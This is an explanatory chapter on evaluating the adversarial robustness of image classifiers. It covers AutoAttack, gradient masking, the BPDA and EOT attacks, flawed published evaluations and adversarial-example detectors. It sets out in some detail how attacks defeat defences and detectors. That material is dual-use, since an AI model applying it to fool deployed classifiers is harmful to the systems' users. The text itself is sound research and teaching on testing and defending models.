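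Cross-entropy fails when a network is extremely confident. Multiplying the panda logits by 1,000 makes them 2,000, 1,000 and 0. The classifier labels every image as before, but softmax now assigns panda a probability that a computer rounds to exactly 1. The gradient of the loss becomes zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found this problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence, where almost every entry of the gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made PGD far more effective.

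They proposed a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

DLR = −(true logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

For the original panda logits, this is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. After the multiplication, it is −(2,000 − 1,000)/(2,000 − 0), which is also −0.5, so rescaling the logits can no longer hide a weakness.

On 43 models trained to resist L∞ attacks, the best fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss gave an average robust accuracy of 54.84%. Changing to the DLR loss caused most of the further reduction, lowering the average to 50.47%, and also changing to Auto-PGD lowered it to 48.53%.

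AutoAttack runs four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, for 100 steps.
- Auto-PGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss, for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a white-box attack that looks for the smallest successful change, also for 100 steps towards each of nine wrong classes.
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries.

The model passes the test on an image only if all four attacks in the ensemble fail. Suppose a model classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and one attack succeeds on 30 of those 90 while another succeeds on 28. If both attacks succeed on 25 of the same images, together they cause 33 errors, and robust accuracy is at most 57%. Attacks that work in different ways tend to succeed on different images, which is why the ensemble includes one that uses no gradients.

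Croce and Hein tested over 50 models from 35 papers. For all but two, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. AutoAttack used the same settings every time, so anyone can run it on a new defence without tuning, and results from different laboratories are comparable. Croce and Hein present it as the minimum test for a new defence. However, because its settings are public and fixed, a developer could design a defence that resists its four attacks but fails against an adaptive one.

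### RobustBench and the best current results

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack's software warns that its estimate of robust accuracy may be too high. The leaderboard's table, which Carlini reproduces in *Initial Query*, gives the AutoAttack result and the lowest known robust accuracy in separate columns.

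To enter the leaderboard, models must generally have non-zero gradients, give the same output each time for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. According to the project's documentation, mirrored by Ecosyste.ms, defences outside these limits often hinder gradient attacks without making the model much more robust. AutoAttack is also less reliable on such defences, so developers who use randomness, for example, need a test designed for their system.

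A late-2020 edition of RobustBench listed an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255. Four published defences had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, and the best model reached 65.87%.

Progress since then has been gradual. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reported June 2024 records of 75.28% on CIFAR-10, up from 73.71%, and 62.12% on ImageNet, up from 59.56%. The ImageNet budget is only 4/255, so results on the two datasets are not directly comparable. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still listed the MeanSparse model as the most robust on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard in July 2026. The newest of the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's count dates from 2024, and more recent work outside the leaderboard may have done better.

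MeanSparse, the record-holding method, gives some reason for caution. It takes an adversarially trained network and replaces internal signals close to their average with that average. This removes small variations, including some caused by an attacker, but it also makes the gradient through those signals zero, which can weaken gradient attacks. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, is only a partial check for this problem.

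Making a model robust also lowers its clean accuracy. The MeanSparse model labels 93.6% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 images correctly, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison. If the ordinary model misclassifies every perturbed input, the robust one makes fewer mistakes overall only when more than about 7% of inputs are perturbed (5.9/(5.9 + 75.28)). Most defended models have a worse trade-off, with the 98 CIFAR-10 models averaging 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy.

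### An ordinary test of five networks

Many published tests are much simpler than AutoAttack. Zarras and colleagues built a tool called EVAISION and used it to run FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack on five networks. One was a fully connected network, which treats an image as a list of numbers. The others were convolutional networks, which detect local patterns: LeNet, a small design called Simple CNN, MobileNetV2 and VGG11. They ran each attack five times on each network, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothes).

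The study reports how much each attack lowered accuracy, the percentage of images classified correctly. The results below show accuracy before and after an FGSM attack at ε = 0.2. The figures after the attack are the original accuracy minus the reported drop.

| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 92 → 24 | 87 → 33 | 39 → 15 |
| LeNet | 91 → 80 | 82 → 39 | 48 → 19 |
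| Simple CNN | 96 → 12 | 89 → 25 | 61 → 18 |
| MobileNetV2 | 96 → 88 | 84 → 19 | 18 → 15 |
| VGG11 | 96 → 92 | 87 → 27 | 50 → 19 |

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy each network lost mostly reflects its accuracy before the attack rather than its robustness. Simple CNN lost 43 points and MobileNetV2 only 3, but MobileNetV2 started at 18%, not far above the 10% expected from random guessing. After the attack, all five networks scored between 15% and 19%, with Simple CNN slightly ahead of MobileNetV2.

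The attack settings make the attacks hard to compare. PGD had a budget of 0.1 but took only 40 steps of 0.001, so it could move a pixel value by at most 0.04 from its starting point, a fifth of what FGSM was allowed. The fully connected network did slightly better under PGD than under FGSM, which is unsurprising given the smaller changes.

The Carlini-Wagner attack ran for at most 10 iterations, whereas its inventors used 10,000 in each round. It raised VGG11's error rate on MNIST by only 2 percentage points. This is more likely because the attack stopped too early than because the network is deep, which is the explanation Zarras and colleagues give. The attack has no fixed limit on how much it can change an image, so with enough iterations it should find a successful change for nearly every image. In Carlini and Wagner's own tests on MNIST, it succeeded every time.

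DeepFool did the most consistent damage, but its changes were easier to see. The study measured accuracy, confidence and several related scores, but not the size of the perturbations, so it can't show whether DeepFool was a better attack or just made larger changes.

Zarras and colleagues acknowledge that they did not tune the attacks for each network and tested no defences or detectors. They also ran only white-box attacks. The successful attacks show that these networks are vulnerable, but the study's rankings of the networks are much less certain, since some attacks may have failed only because of their settings. Running AutoAttack on all five networks at several perturbation budgets would compare them better.

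## Checking that a failed attack means something

Measured robust accuracy is too high whenever an attack misses adversarial examples, so evaluators have to show that the attack was working before they report that a model passed.

### Why attacks miss adversarial examples

PGD and many other attacks follow the gradient, and some defences make the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples. Researchers call this gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, describes three ways in which a defence can cause it:

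- A step such as rounding has no useful slope, or the computer's arithmetic breaks down, so the gradient is missing or wrong.
- The defence makes random choices, so the gradient changes each time the attacker computes it.
- The defence runs a very long computation, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or grows enormously on its way back through it.

An attack can also fail because it stops too soon. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) re-examined an ensemble of networks whose developers had tested it with only 10 steps of PGD. On a sample of 100 images, the ensemble's accuracy was 48% after 10 steps and 0% after 100 steps.

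They also found a programming error in how four widely used attack libraries implemented PGD. The software returned the last image it had tried, even if the model classified that image correctly and had misclassified an earlier one. In the test of a defence that transforms its inputs at random, this error hid successful attacks on 33% of the images.

An attack sometimes fails because the loss it maximises is a poor measure of success. Suppose one perturbed photograph of a panda gets probabilities of 40% for panda, 30% for gibbon and 30% for truck, while another gets 45% for panda and 55% for gibbon. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the true class, so it is 0.92 for the first image and 0.80 for the second. An attack that maximises cross-entropy would therefore choose the first image, even though only the second fools the classifier. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in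 *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe such losses as not consistent, because an attack could maximise the loss and still not fool the model.

Detectors make it more likely that a weak attack will be mistaken for a robust model. One detector that Pintor and colleagues tested treats "adversarial" as an extra class and rejects any image assigned to it. An attack that only pushes an image away from its true label can push it into this class, and the attack then counts as a failure. When they ran the attack for more steps and changed its loss to avoid the rejection class, robust accuracy fell from 75% to 3%.

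### Replacing a step that has no useful gradient

Many defences clean up an image before classifying it. Suppose a preprocessor g rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1 and passes the result to a network f. Values of 0.52 and 0.53 both become 0.5. By the chain rule, the gradient of f(g(x)) is the gradient of f at g(x) multiplied by the slope of g. That slope is zero almost everywhere, so the attacker's gradient is zero too.

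The rounding doesn't remove the adversarial examples, though. With a budget of 8/255, or about 0.031, the attacker can raise 0.52 to just over 0.55, which rounds to 0.6. The network's input then changes by 0.1, from 0.5 to 0.6, which is about three times the budget.

Athalye and colleagues attack such defences with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). Since g(x) is close to x, they treat the slope of g as 1:

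∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂)

If a defence rounds the image's pixel values, the attacker runs the real defence forwards, computes the network's gradient at the rounded image, and uses it to change the unrounded one. If a defence step changes its input too much for this to work, the attacker substitutes a similar differentiable function, but only to compute the gradient. Athalye and colleagues found that using the substitute in the forward pass as well made the attack much weaker or useless. This method, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), produces slightly wrong gradients, so the attack often needs more iterations.

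Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000, and a small change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged. Its developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. An attack using BPDA lowered that to 30%, below the 47% that adversarial training achieved alone.

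### Averaging over random choices

Other defences alter the image or the network at random each time they run. A gradient from one run shows how to fool that run, but the next one will be different. Expectation over Transformation (EOT) looks for an image that fools the model on average. If t is a random transformation,

∇ₓ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x))

so the attacker can draw n transformations, compute a gradient for each and take the average.

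For example, the average gradient for one pixel might be 0.1, while single runs vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. If the variation follows a normal distribution, one run gives the right sign only 54% of the time. Averaging 100 runs raises this to 84%, and averaging 400 raises it to 98%.

When a defence is random, averaging the gradient over a small number of runs at each step can be enough, because the attack takes many steps. One defence switches off parts of the network at random, and its developers had tested it only with a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at every step and reduced the defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%.

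Another defence, for ImageNet, randomly resizes each image and adds a border, which can produce about 12,500 different results. Its developers reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and considered an attack over many more of these results computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong all ten times it was tested.

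### What happened to nine published defences

These three defences were among the nine from ICLR 2018 that were claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Using new attacks, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the nine completely and one partly. All seven relied on masked gradients. Each of the six, used on its own, kept between 0% and 9% accuracy under the new attacks.

Defense-GAN, the defence that partly survived, replaces a picture of a digit with the closest picture that a generative network can produce, and classifies that instead. It still labelled 55% of MNIST images correctly under attack. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the pictures the generative network can produce, and a perfect version of the defence would leave these unchanged. The real version does not always find the closest picture, and this spoiled many of the attacks.

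The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training. One kept 47% accuracy at a budget of 0.031 and the other 15% at 0.015, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute either claim.

### k-Winners-Take-All

The k-Winners-Take-All defence is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the rest to zero. If a layer produces 3.0, 2.9, 1.2 and 0.4, and k is 1, the next layer receives 3.0, 0, 0 and 0. A tiny change to the image might swap the first two outputs, so that the next layer receives 0, 3.0, 0 and 0. Switches like this throughout the network make its final output change abruptly.

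On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the developers claimed robust accuracies of 13.1% for an ordinary network with this defence and 50.0% for an adversarially trained one. According to Tramèr and colleagues, they ran attacks for only 20 to 40 steps, without restarts. They also relied on transfer attacks as the strongest black-box test, although these are often weak unless the model used to create the attack is very similar to the target.

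Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the model's scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, within a 0.1% change to the input. The gradient at the current image describes only the flat stretch around it, so it can't be used to predict the next jump.

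Their final attack averaged gradients over a neighbourhood of the image. Apart from a constant factor, which doesn't affect the direction, it used

g(x) = (1/M) Σⱼ ∇ₓ L(f(x + δⱼ), y)

where each δⱼ is random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 and M is 20,000. The defence itself is not random, but averaging over nearby images smooths its fluctuations much as EOT smooths out random choices. The attack took 100 steps, which comes to about two million gradient computations per image. Robust accuracy fell from 13.1% to 0% for the ordinary network and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one.

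Adversarial training alone keeps more than 40% accuracy at this budget, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the network far less robust. Tramèr and colleagues saw the same pattern in other combined defences. If the added defence stops the attack used in adversarial training from finding strong adversarial examples, the network doesn't learn to resist them.

### Signs of a broken attack

Some results are impossible if an attack is working properly. An evaluator can therefore find many faults with a few extra runs:

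- An attack with no perturbation limit must succeed on every image. The attacker could replace the image with one from another class, so any failure is the attack's fault. An L∞ budget of 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale is already enough to turn every image the same solid grey.
- A larger budget must not lower the success rate, because it includes every perturbation that the smaller budget allows. A much larger budget should raise the success rate clearly.
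- More steps must not help the defender. An attack that keeps its best result can't lose ground by continuing, so if robust accuracy rises, the attack is discarding successes. If robust accuracy is still falling at the last step, the attack needs more steps.
- Iterative attacks must beat single-step ones, because they can correct their course along the way. If FGSM does better than PGD, PGD has probably got stuck.
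- White-box attacks must do at least as well as black-box attacks and random search, because they use more information. Thermometer encoding failed this check in its developers' own results. Adversarial examples transferred from another model reduced its accuracy to 67%, while the white-box attack left it at 80%.
- If any attack fools the model on an image, the evaluator must count that image as a failure. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked.

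The check on steps is inconvenient for developers because long attacks take a lot of computation. Athalye and colleagues argue that limiting an attacker's computation is meaningless at this scale. A model that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

If three attacks leave a model with accuracies of 90%, 85% and 5%, the average is 60%, but an attacker can choose the third and reduce accuracy to 5%. The evaluator should therefore take the worst result for each image, as AutoAttack does, and then average over images.

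### DEEPSEC and the problem with averages

*DEEPSEC*, a platform that Ling, Ji and colleagues published in 2019, compared many attacks and defences under one system and ranked the defences by their average security against all the attacks. Carlini (2019), in *A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis of Deep Learning*, objects that security depends on the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a defence labelled NAT had the best average, although other tests had found it less robust than the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues.

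Some averages also combined results for different distances, which doesn't reflect how anyone would attack a system. Carlini works out that a score of 60% would mean that an attacker who picks a distance at random (L∞ half the time, L2 45% of the time and L0 5%), then picks a random attack designed for it, fails 60% of the time.

The individual results had problems too. Ling and colleagues created adversarial examples for undefended models and tested them on defended ones, so they measured only whether the examples transferred. Their version of FGSM fooled an MNIST model 30.4% of the time at ε = 0.3, while Carlini's version fooled the same model 66% of the time. In another MNIST test, attacks did worse with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, which could not happen if they worked properly.

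A single-step attack called LLC fooled an adversarially trained model fewer times than its iterative version, ILLC, even though its success rate in one table was higher, at 39% compared with 16.3%. Each rate covered only the examples that had fooled the undefended model, which numbered 134 for LLC and 1,000 for ILLC. LLC therefore fooled the defended model about 52 times and ILLC 163 times.

DEEPSEC reported no error bars. When Carlini ran its FGSM attack 16 times, the success rate averaged 32.7% with a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Many of the gaps between attacks in the published results could therefore be due to chance. He concludes that readers should disregard the main results except as evidence about transfer.

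### Automatic warnings

Checking for these faults by hand takes time and expertise, and Pintor and colleagues note that researchers had mostly neglected earlier guidelines. They therefore wrote software that looks for six warning signs and suggests a remedy for each.

| Warning sign | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | Use BPDA |
| The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image | Use EOT |
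| The final image fails, but an earlier one succeeded | Return the best image found |
| The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or a different step size |
| The image fools a simplified copy of the model but not the defended model | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| An attack with no perturbation limit fails | Change the loss |

Pintor and colleagues tried the software on seven defences, most of which other researchers had already shown to be weaker than claimed. Every original evaluation triggered at least one warning. Robust accuracy in those evaluations ranged from 32% to 95%, and the remedies lowered it to at most 9%, on samples of 100 images. The software gave no warnings for two evaluations that they considered sound, one of an undefended network and one of an adversarially trained network.

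Pintor and colleagues also tested six more recent defences, most of them listed on RobustBench, with two versions of Auto-PGD. In every case, the attack failed on at least 2 of 10 images even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. They call these evaluations unreliable. The failures show that Auto-PGD got stuck, but the published scores may still be correct, since other attacks in AutoAttack might succeed on the same images.

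An attack that fails without triggering any warnings does not prove that the model is robust. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known kinds of bug but cannot show that a program has none.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, give the attack a problem with a known answer. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then run the original attack to see if it finds one. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

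1. Draw random points around the image, typically 999 inside the budget and one at its edge.
2. Keep the whole network except its last layer. Train a new last layer to put the image and the inner points in one class and the edge point in another.
3. Check that the new layer separates the two groups perfectly, which makes the edge point an adversarial example. If it doesn't, skip the image.
4. Run the attack on the altered model, and try random points as a comparison.

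An attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images. Random search must do much worse, or the test is too easy to be informative. The evaluator can make the test harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted example, which leaves fewer other adversarial examples to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues tried this test on a defence that had kept 32.32% accuracy under its developers' PGD attack, 8.16% under Auto-PGD and 0.71% under FAB. As they made the test harder, PGD and Auto-PGD succeeded less often, but FAB still succeeded every time. A test can be so hard that even a good attack fails, so they recommend starting with the hardest version, making it easier until the attack almost always succeeds, and then checking that random search still does badly.

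An attack on a model with a detector must change the label without being flagged, so the evaluator needs two tests. In the regular test, the evaluator plants an adversarial example that the detector does not flag, and the attack must find one like it. But the developers tuned the detector for the original classifier, and it may flag almost nothing in the altered classifier used in the test, so an attack that ignores the detector could pass.

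The inverted test deals with this by planting an example that the detector does flag. The attack must change the label and trigger the detector. If the detector rarely flags anything, an attack that ignores it will seldom do both by chance. An attack must pass both tests to count as adequate.

### How published evaluations did

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the tests to the evaluations of 13 peer-reviewed defences, three of which used detectors. Eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the remaining two.

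One of the two defences had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its developers' attack found the planted example only 4% of the time, because a coding mistake let some of the network's internal settings change while the attack was running. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed the mistake and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found the planted example every time, and the defence's robust accuracy fell to 1% or less.

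The other was a detector with a reported robust accuracy of 99%. Its developers' attack ignored the detector and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. An attack that accounted for the detector scored 99% and cut robust accuracy to below 12%.

An attack's successes are still valid if it fails the test. Four of the improved attacks that broke these defences also failed the test, which suggests that even better attacks exist.

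Two flawed evaluations passed the planted-example test. In one case the test was too easy, as random search found an adversarial example more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked, but the developers had set it to move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't catch this mistake, because the altered model labels every original image correctly.

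## Building a detector from the perturbations

Any attack that can test a model can also supply training data for a detector. Nobody has to label the perturbed copies by hand, because whoever ran the attack knows which images it changed. For example, adding a perturbed copy of each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images gives 100,000 examples, half clean and half perturbed. Telling the two halves apart is an ordinary binary classification task.

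In 2017 it was not clear that a network could learn this task. People usually can't see the perturbations, and because many are possible for each image, an attack might produce them with no consistent pattern. A detector can learn to recognise only attacks that leave similar traces on different images.

### A detector attached to a frozen classifier

Metzen and colleagues froze the parameters of a trained classifier and attached their detector, a small convolutional network, to one of its layers. The detector takes that layer's outputs, called features, and estimates the probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it with cross-entropy loss. Because the classifier is frozen, adding the detector does not change the labels the classifier assigns.

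The CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, with 91.3% clean accuracy. The detector learned from 45,000 training images and their perturbed copies. Metzen and colleagues trained a separate detector for each attack:

- FGSM.
- The basic iterative method, which repeats small FGSM steps much as PGD does but without a random start. They used an L∞ version and an L2 version.
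- DeepFool, also in an L∞ and an L2 version.

The L∞ budgets for FGSM and the iterative method were small, from one to four brightness levels out of 255.

The test set contained equal numbers of clean and perturbed images, so guessing would score 50%. The detectors were over 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and over 90% accurate against those that cut it below 10%. These results show that the attacks leave regular traces. They are less impressive as a defence, because a detector that is 80% accurate on both clean and perturbed images rejects one clean image in five.

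The detector worked best on FGSM and the iterative method when attached to a middle layer, and on DeepFool when attached to a later one.

Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using a different classifier, VGG16. Detection accuracy was at least 85% in every case except the L2 iterative attack at its smallest budget, where the detector did no better than guessing. Yet a detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget recognised the small perturbations with 78% accuracy, so they did leave traces that the first detector had not learned to detect. This was unusual, since detectors trained on small perturbations generally worked on larger ones from the same attack, but not the other way round.

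### Which other attacks the detector catches

A real attacker may use a different attack from the one the detector was trained on. Metzen and colleagues therefore tested each ImageNet detector against all five attacks. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Tested on | Trained on FGSM | Trained on iterative L∞ | Trained on iterative L2 | Trained on DeepFool L2 | Trained on DeepFool L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
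| FGSM | 89 | 88 | 63 | 84 | 89 |
| Iterative L∞ | 84 | 87 | 61 | 81 | 89 |
| Iterative L2 | 66 | 74 | 90 | 88 | 87 |
| DeepFool L2 | 61 | 66 | 78 | 85 | 81 |
| DeepFool L∞ | 80 | 83 | 69 | 83 | 91 |

The detector trained on FGSM is 89% accurate on FGSM and 61% accurate on the L2 version of DeepFool. Accuracy here is the average of the share of adversarial images caught and the share of clean images accepted. Both tests use the same clean images, so the share accepted is the same, and the whole drop comes from missed adversarial images. If both shares were 89% for FGSM, the detector would catch only 33% of the DeepFool images, because (33 + 89)/2 = 61.

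The detectors trained on DeepFool did well against every attack, scoring at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, however, they did not work well on other attacks, while those trained on the iterative method worked fairly well on DeepFool. Results from only one of these datasets would therefore have been misleading about which attack to train on. Across both datasets, detectors transferred best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

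Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, objected that any set of generated examples covers only an unknown fraction of the possible attacks, and that future changes to the attacks might get past the detector.

### Attacking the classifier and the detector together

All these attacks were oblivious. Metzen and colleagues also tried an attacker who has the gradients of both networks. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel value by a small step size times

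(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓL_cls) + σ · sign(∇ₓL_det)

Here L_cls is the classifier's loss for the true label and L_det is the detector's loss for the label "adversarial". Raising L_det makes the detector more likely to label the image clean. The number σ sets the balance between the two gradients. With σ = 0.3, a pixel value moves by a full step if both gradients point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, it moves by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step in the direction that fools the classifier.

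With σ = 1, the attacker tries only to avoid detection, and can do so by leaving the image unchanged. Metzen and colleagues therefore counted only images that the classifier misclassified. They tried eleven values of σ with a perturbation budget of one brightness level. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier's accuracy stayed below 30%.

They then trained a detector against this attack. They generated new perturbed images for every batch, using the current detector's gradients and a random σ, instead of preparing the images beforehand. The attack and the detector could have kept adapting to each other indefinitely, but in practice training stabilized. The new detector's accuracy stayed above 70% for every σ.

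Metzen and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the improvement. There may be fewer images that fool both networks, or such images may still exist but be harder to find using gradients. The second would be a form of gradient masking, and their experiment can't distinguish the two. They also tested the detector only against the kind of attack used in its training. Carlini and Wagner later got past detectors of this design.

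### An extra class or a separate network

A developer can also build the detector into the classifier. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) added an output class for adversarial inputs and trained the classifier on clean and perturbed examples together. A digit classifier then has eleven classes instead of ten. Their datasets were MNIST, a collection of Android apps with and without malware, and a medical dataset.

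On two of the three datasets, the extra class caught over 80% of adversarial examples. On the third it often missed them, but the attacker needed a perturbation 150% larger to succeed. Many of the missed examples had only small perturbations, and the classifier often labelled these correctly, so those misses did no harm. The model also caught a higher share of the examples made on a substitute model than of those made with full access to it.

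The review *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that the models were small and had few classes, so the method may not work at larger scale. Grosse and colleagues noted in a footnote that optimisation-based attacks, which need more computation, could defeat it.

Gong and colleagues trained a separate network to tell clean data from adversarial data made with the classifier, according to *Adversarial Detection without Model Information* (2022). Like Metzen's design, this leaves the classifier unchanged, whereas adding an extra class requires retraining it. In all three designs, the developer needs attack examples before training can start.

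### Detectors based on feature statistics

Another approach is to describe what clean data look like and flag anything that doesn't fit. An image made of random pixel values looks like static, so natural images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Researchers call this part the data manifold. Feinman and colleagues assume that an adversarial perturbation, which alters an image without meaningfully changing what it shows, pushes the image off the manifold.

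To measure this, they use the features from the classifier's last hidden layer, written φ(x). If the classifier labels an image x a gibbon, they compare it with the training images of gibbons:

K(x) = Σᵢ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² )

The sum runs over the training images xᵢ of that class, and σ here is a width the developer chooses. If σ is 1, a training image at distance 0.5 adds 0.78 to the total, while one at distance 2 adds only 0.02. A panda that an attack has disguised as a gibbon should have few real gibbons nearby, and so a low total. In a small experiment on MNIST, Feinman and colleagues followed several images through an iterative attack. The density for the true class fell as the density for the wrong class rose, and the two usually crossed near the point where the label changed.

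The density score can miss an adversarial example that lands very close to real images of the wrong class. Feinman and colleagues therefore added a second score, based on dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They left dropout on when testing, ran each image through the network 50 times and measured how much the outputs varied. The outputs should vary more for an image in a region where the network's predictions are uncertain.

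A logistic regression combines the two scores. Feinman and colleagues report its performance as the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random adversarial image gets a higher suspicion score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 50%. The detector's AUC was 92.6% on MNIST and between 85% and 93% across their standard tasks. The harmless images included some with random noise, so the detector could not do well just by flagging every disturbed image. The attacks included FGSM, the basic iterative method and the Carlini-Wagner attack.

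Feinman and colleagues call the method "oblivious to the attack algorithm", which is true of the two scores because they need only a trained classifier and clean data. But the developer still needs labelled clean and adversarial examples to train the logistic regression that combines the scores. Because the regression weighs only two scores, it can memorise much less about a particular attack than a detector network can.

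Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how the data spread out around a point. In a space with many dimensions, most of the points near any location lie close to the edge of the neighbourhood, because that is where most of the volume is. A standard estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from a point to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / r_k) ]

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is estimated from an input's distances to its nearest neighbours. Neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4 give an LID of about 1.4, while neighbours at 3.2, 3.6 and 4 give about 9.1 because they are all nearly as far away as the farthest one. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) proposed that adversarial examples tend to have higher LID than clean images. Its detector computes LID at each layer of the classifier, which requires no attack examples,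 and then uses attack examples to learn how to combine the results.

The third statistic, the Mahalanobis distance, takes account of how much each feature normally varies. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), by Lee and colleagues, computes it at each layer as

(f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the image's features, μ is the average for the nearest class and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. A difference of 2 in the first feature adds (2/2)² = 1 to the total, but the same difference in the second adds (2/0.5)² = 16. Before taking the final measurement, the method nudges the image slightly in the direction that lowers the distance, which improves detection.

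The averages and covariances come from clean data alone. As in Feinman's method, a logistic regression weights the layers, and fitting it to detect attacks requires some attack examples. The Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class's features are roughly Gaussian. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports some support for this assumption, since classifying images by this distance worked at least as well as softmax.

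### What success against one attack shows

Grosse and colleagues give a general argument that detection should be possible. If adversarial examples had the same distribution as the training data, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so the distributions must differ, and a test with enough examples can detect the difference.

This argument shows only that each successful attack differs from clean data in some way. To catch attacks it has never seen, a detector needs a difference that all attacks share, and the argument doesn't show that one exists.

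The mathematics of training makes the problem clearer. Let p(x) be the probability of an input among clean data and q(x) its probability among the attack's outputs. If the training set has equal numbers of both and the detector returns d(x), its average loss is

−½ Σₓ [ p(x) ln(1 − d(x)) + q(x) ln d(x) ]

Setting the derivative to zero for each x gives the best output, d(x) = q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). The detector therefore learns the ratio of q to p. The formula includes no general property of adversarial inputs, and q differs from one attack to another.

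For example, suppose that attacks can leave one of two traces in a classifier's features, A or B:

| Trace | Clean images | First attack | Second attack | Detector trained on the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 90% | 2% | 0.98 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Neither | 96% | 8% | 8% | 0.08 |

The last column is the detector's best output, which for trace A is 90/(90 + 2), or about 0.98. If the detector flags anything above 0.5, it catches 90% of the first attack's images and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones, so it is 94% accurate. It catches only 2% of the second attack's images, so its accuracy there is 50%, the same as guessing. Trace B is just as common in the first attack's images as in clean ones, so the detector could not learn from its training data that trace B indicates an attack.

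Real attacks overlap more than this. The detectors trained on DeepFool in the ImageNet experiment must have learned something common to all five attacks. But those attacks all follow the gradients of the same classifier and make small changes, so the result is evidence only about attacks of that kind.

Changing how the attacker makes the examples can alter q. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested LID on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and found it ineffective for adversarial examples made on another network. They also report limitations when the attack's confidence level varies. An attacker who uses a substitute model for lack of access to the real one could therefore get past a LID detector without knowing the detector exists.

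Detectors based on feature statistics rely less on q, because they mostly model p. But their designers usually choose which statistics to measure by looking at known attacks, so the detectors will miss an attack that leaves those statistics unchanged.

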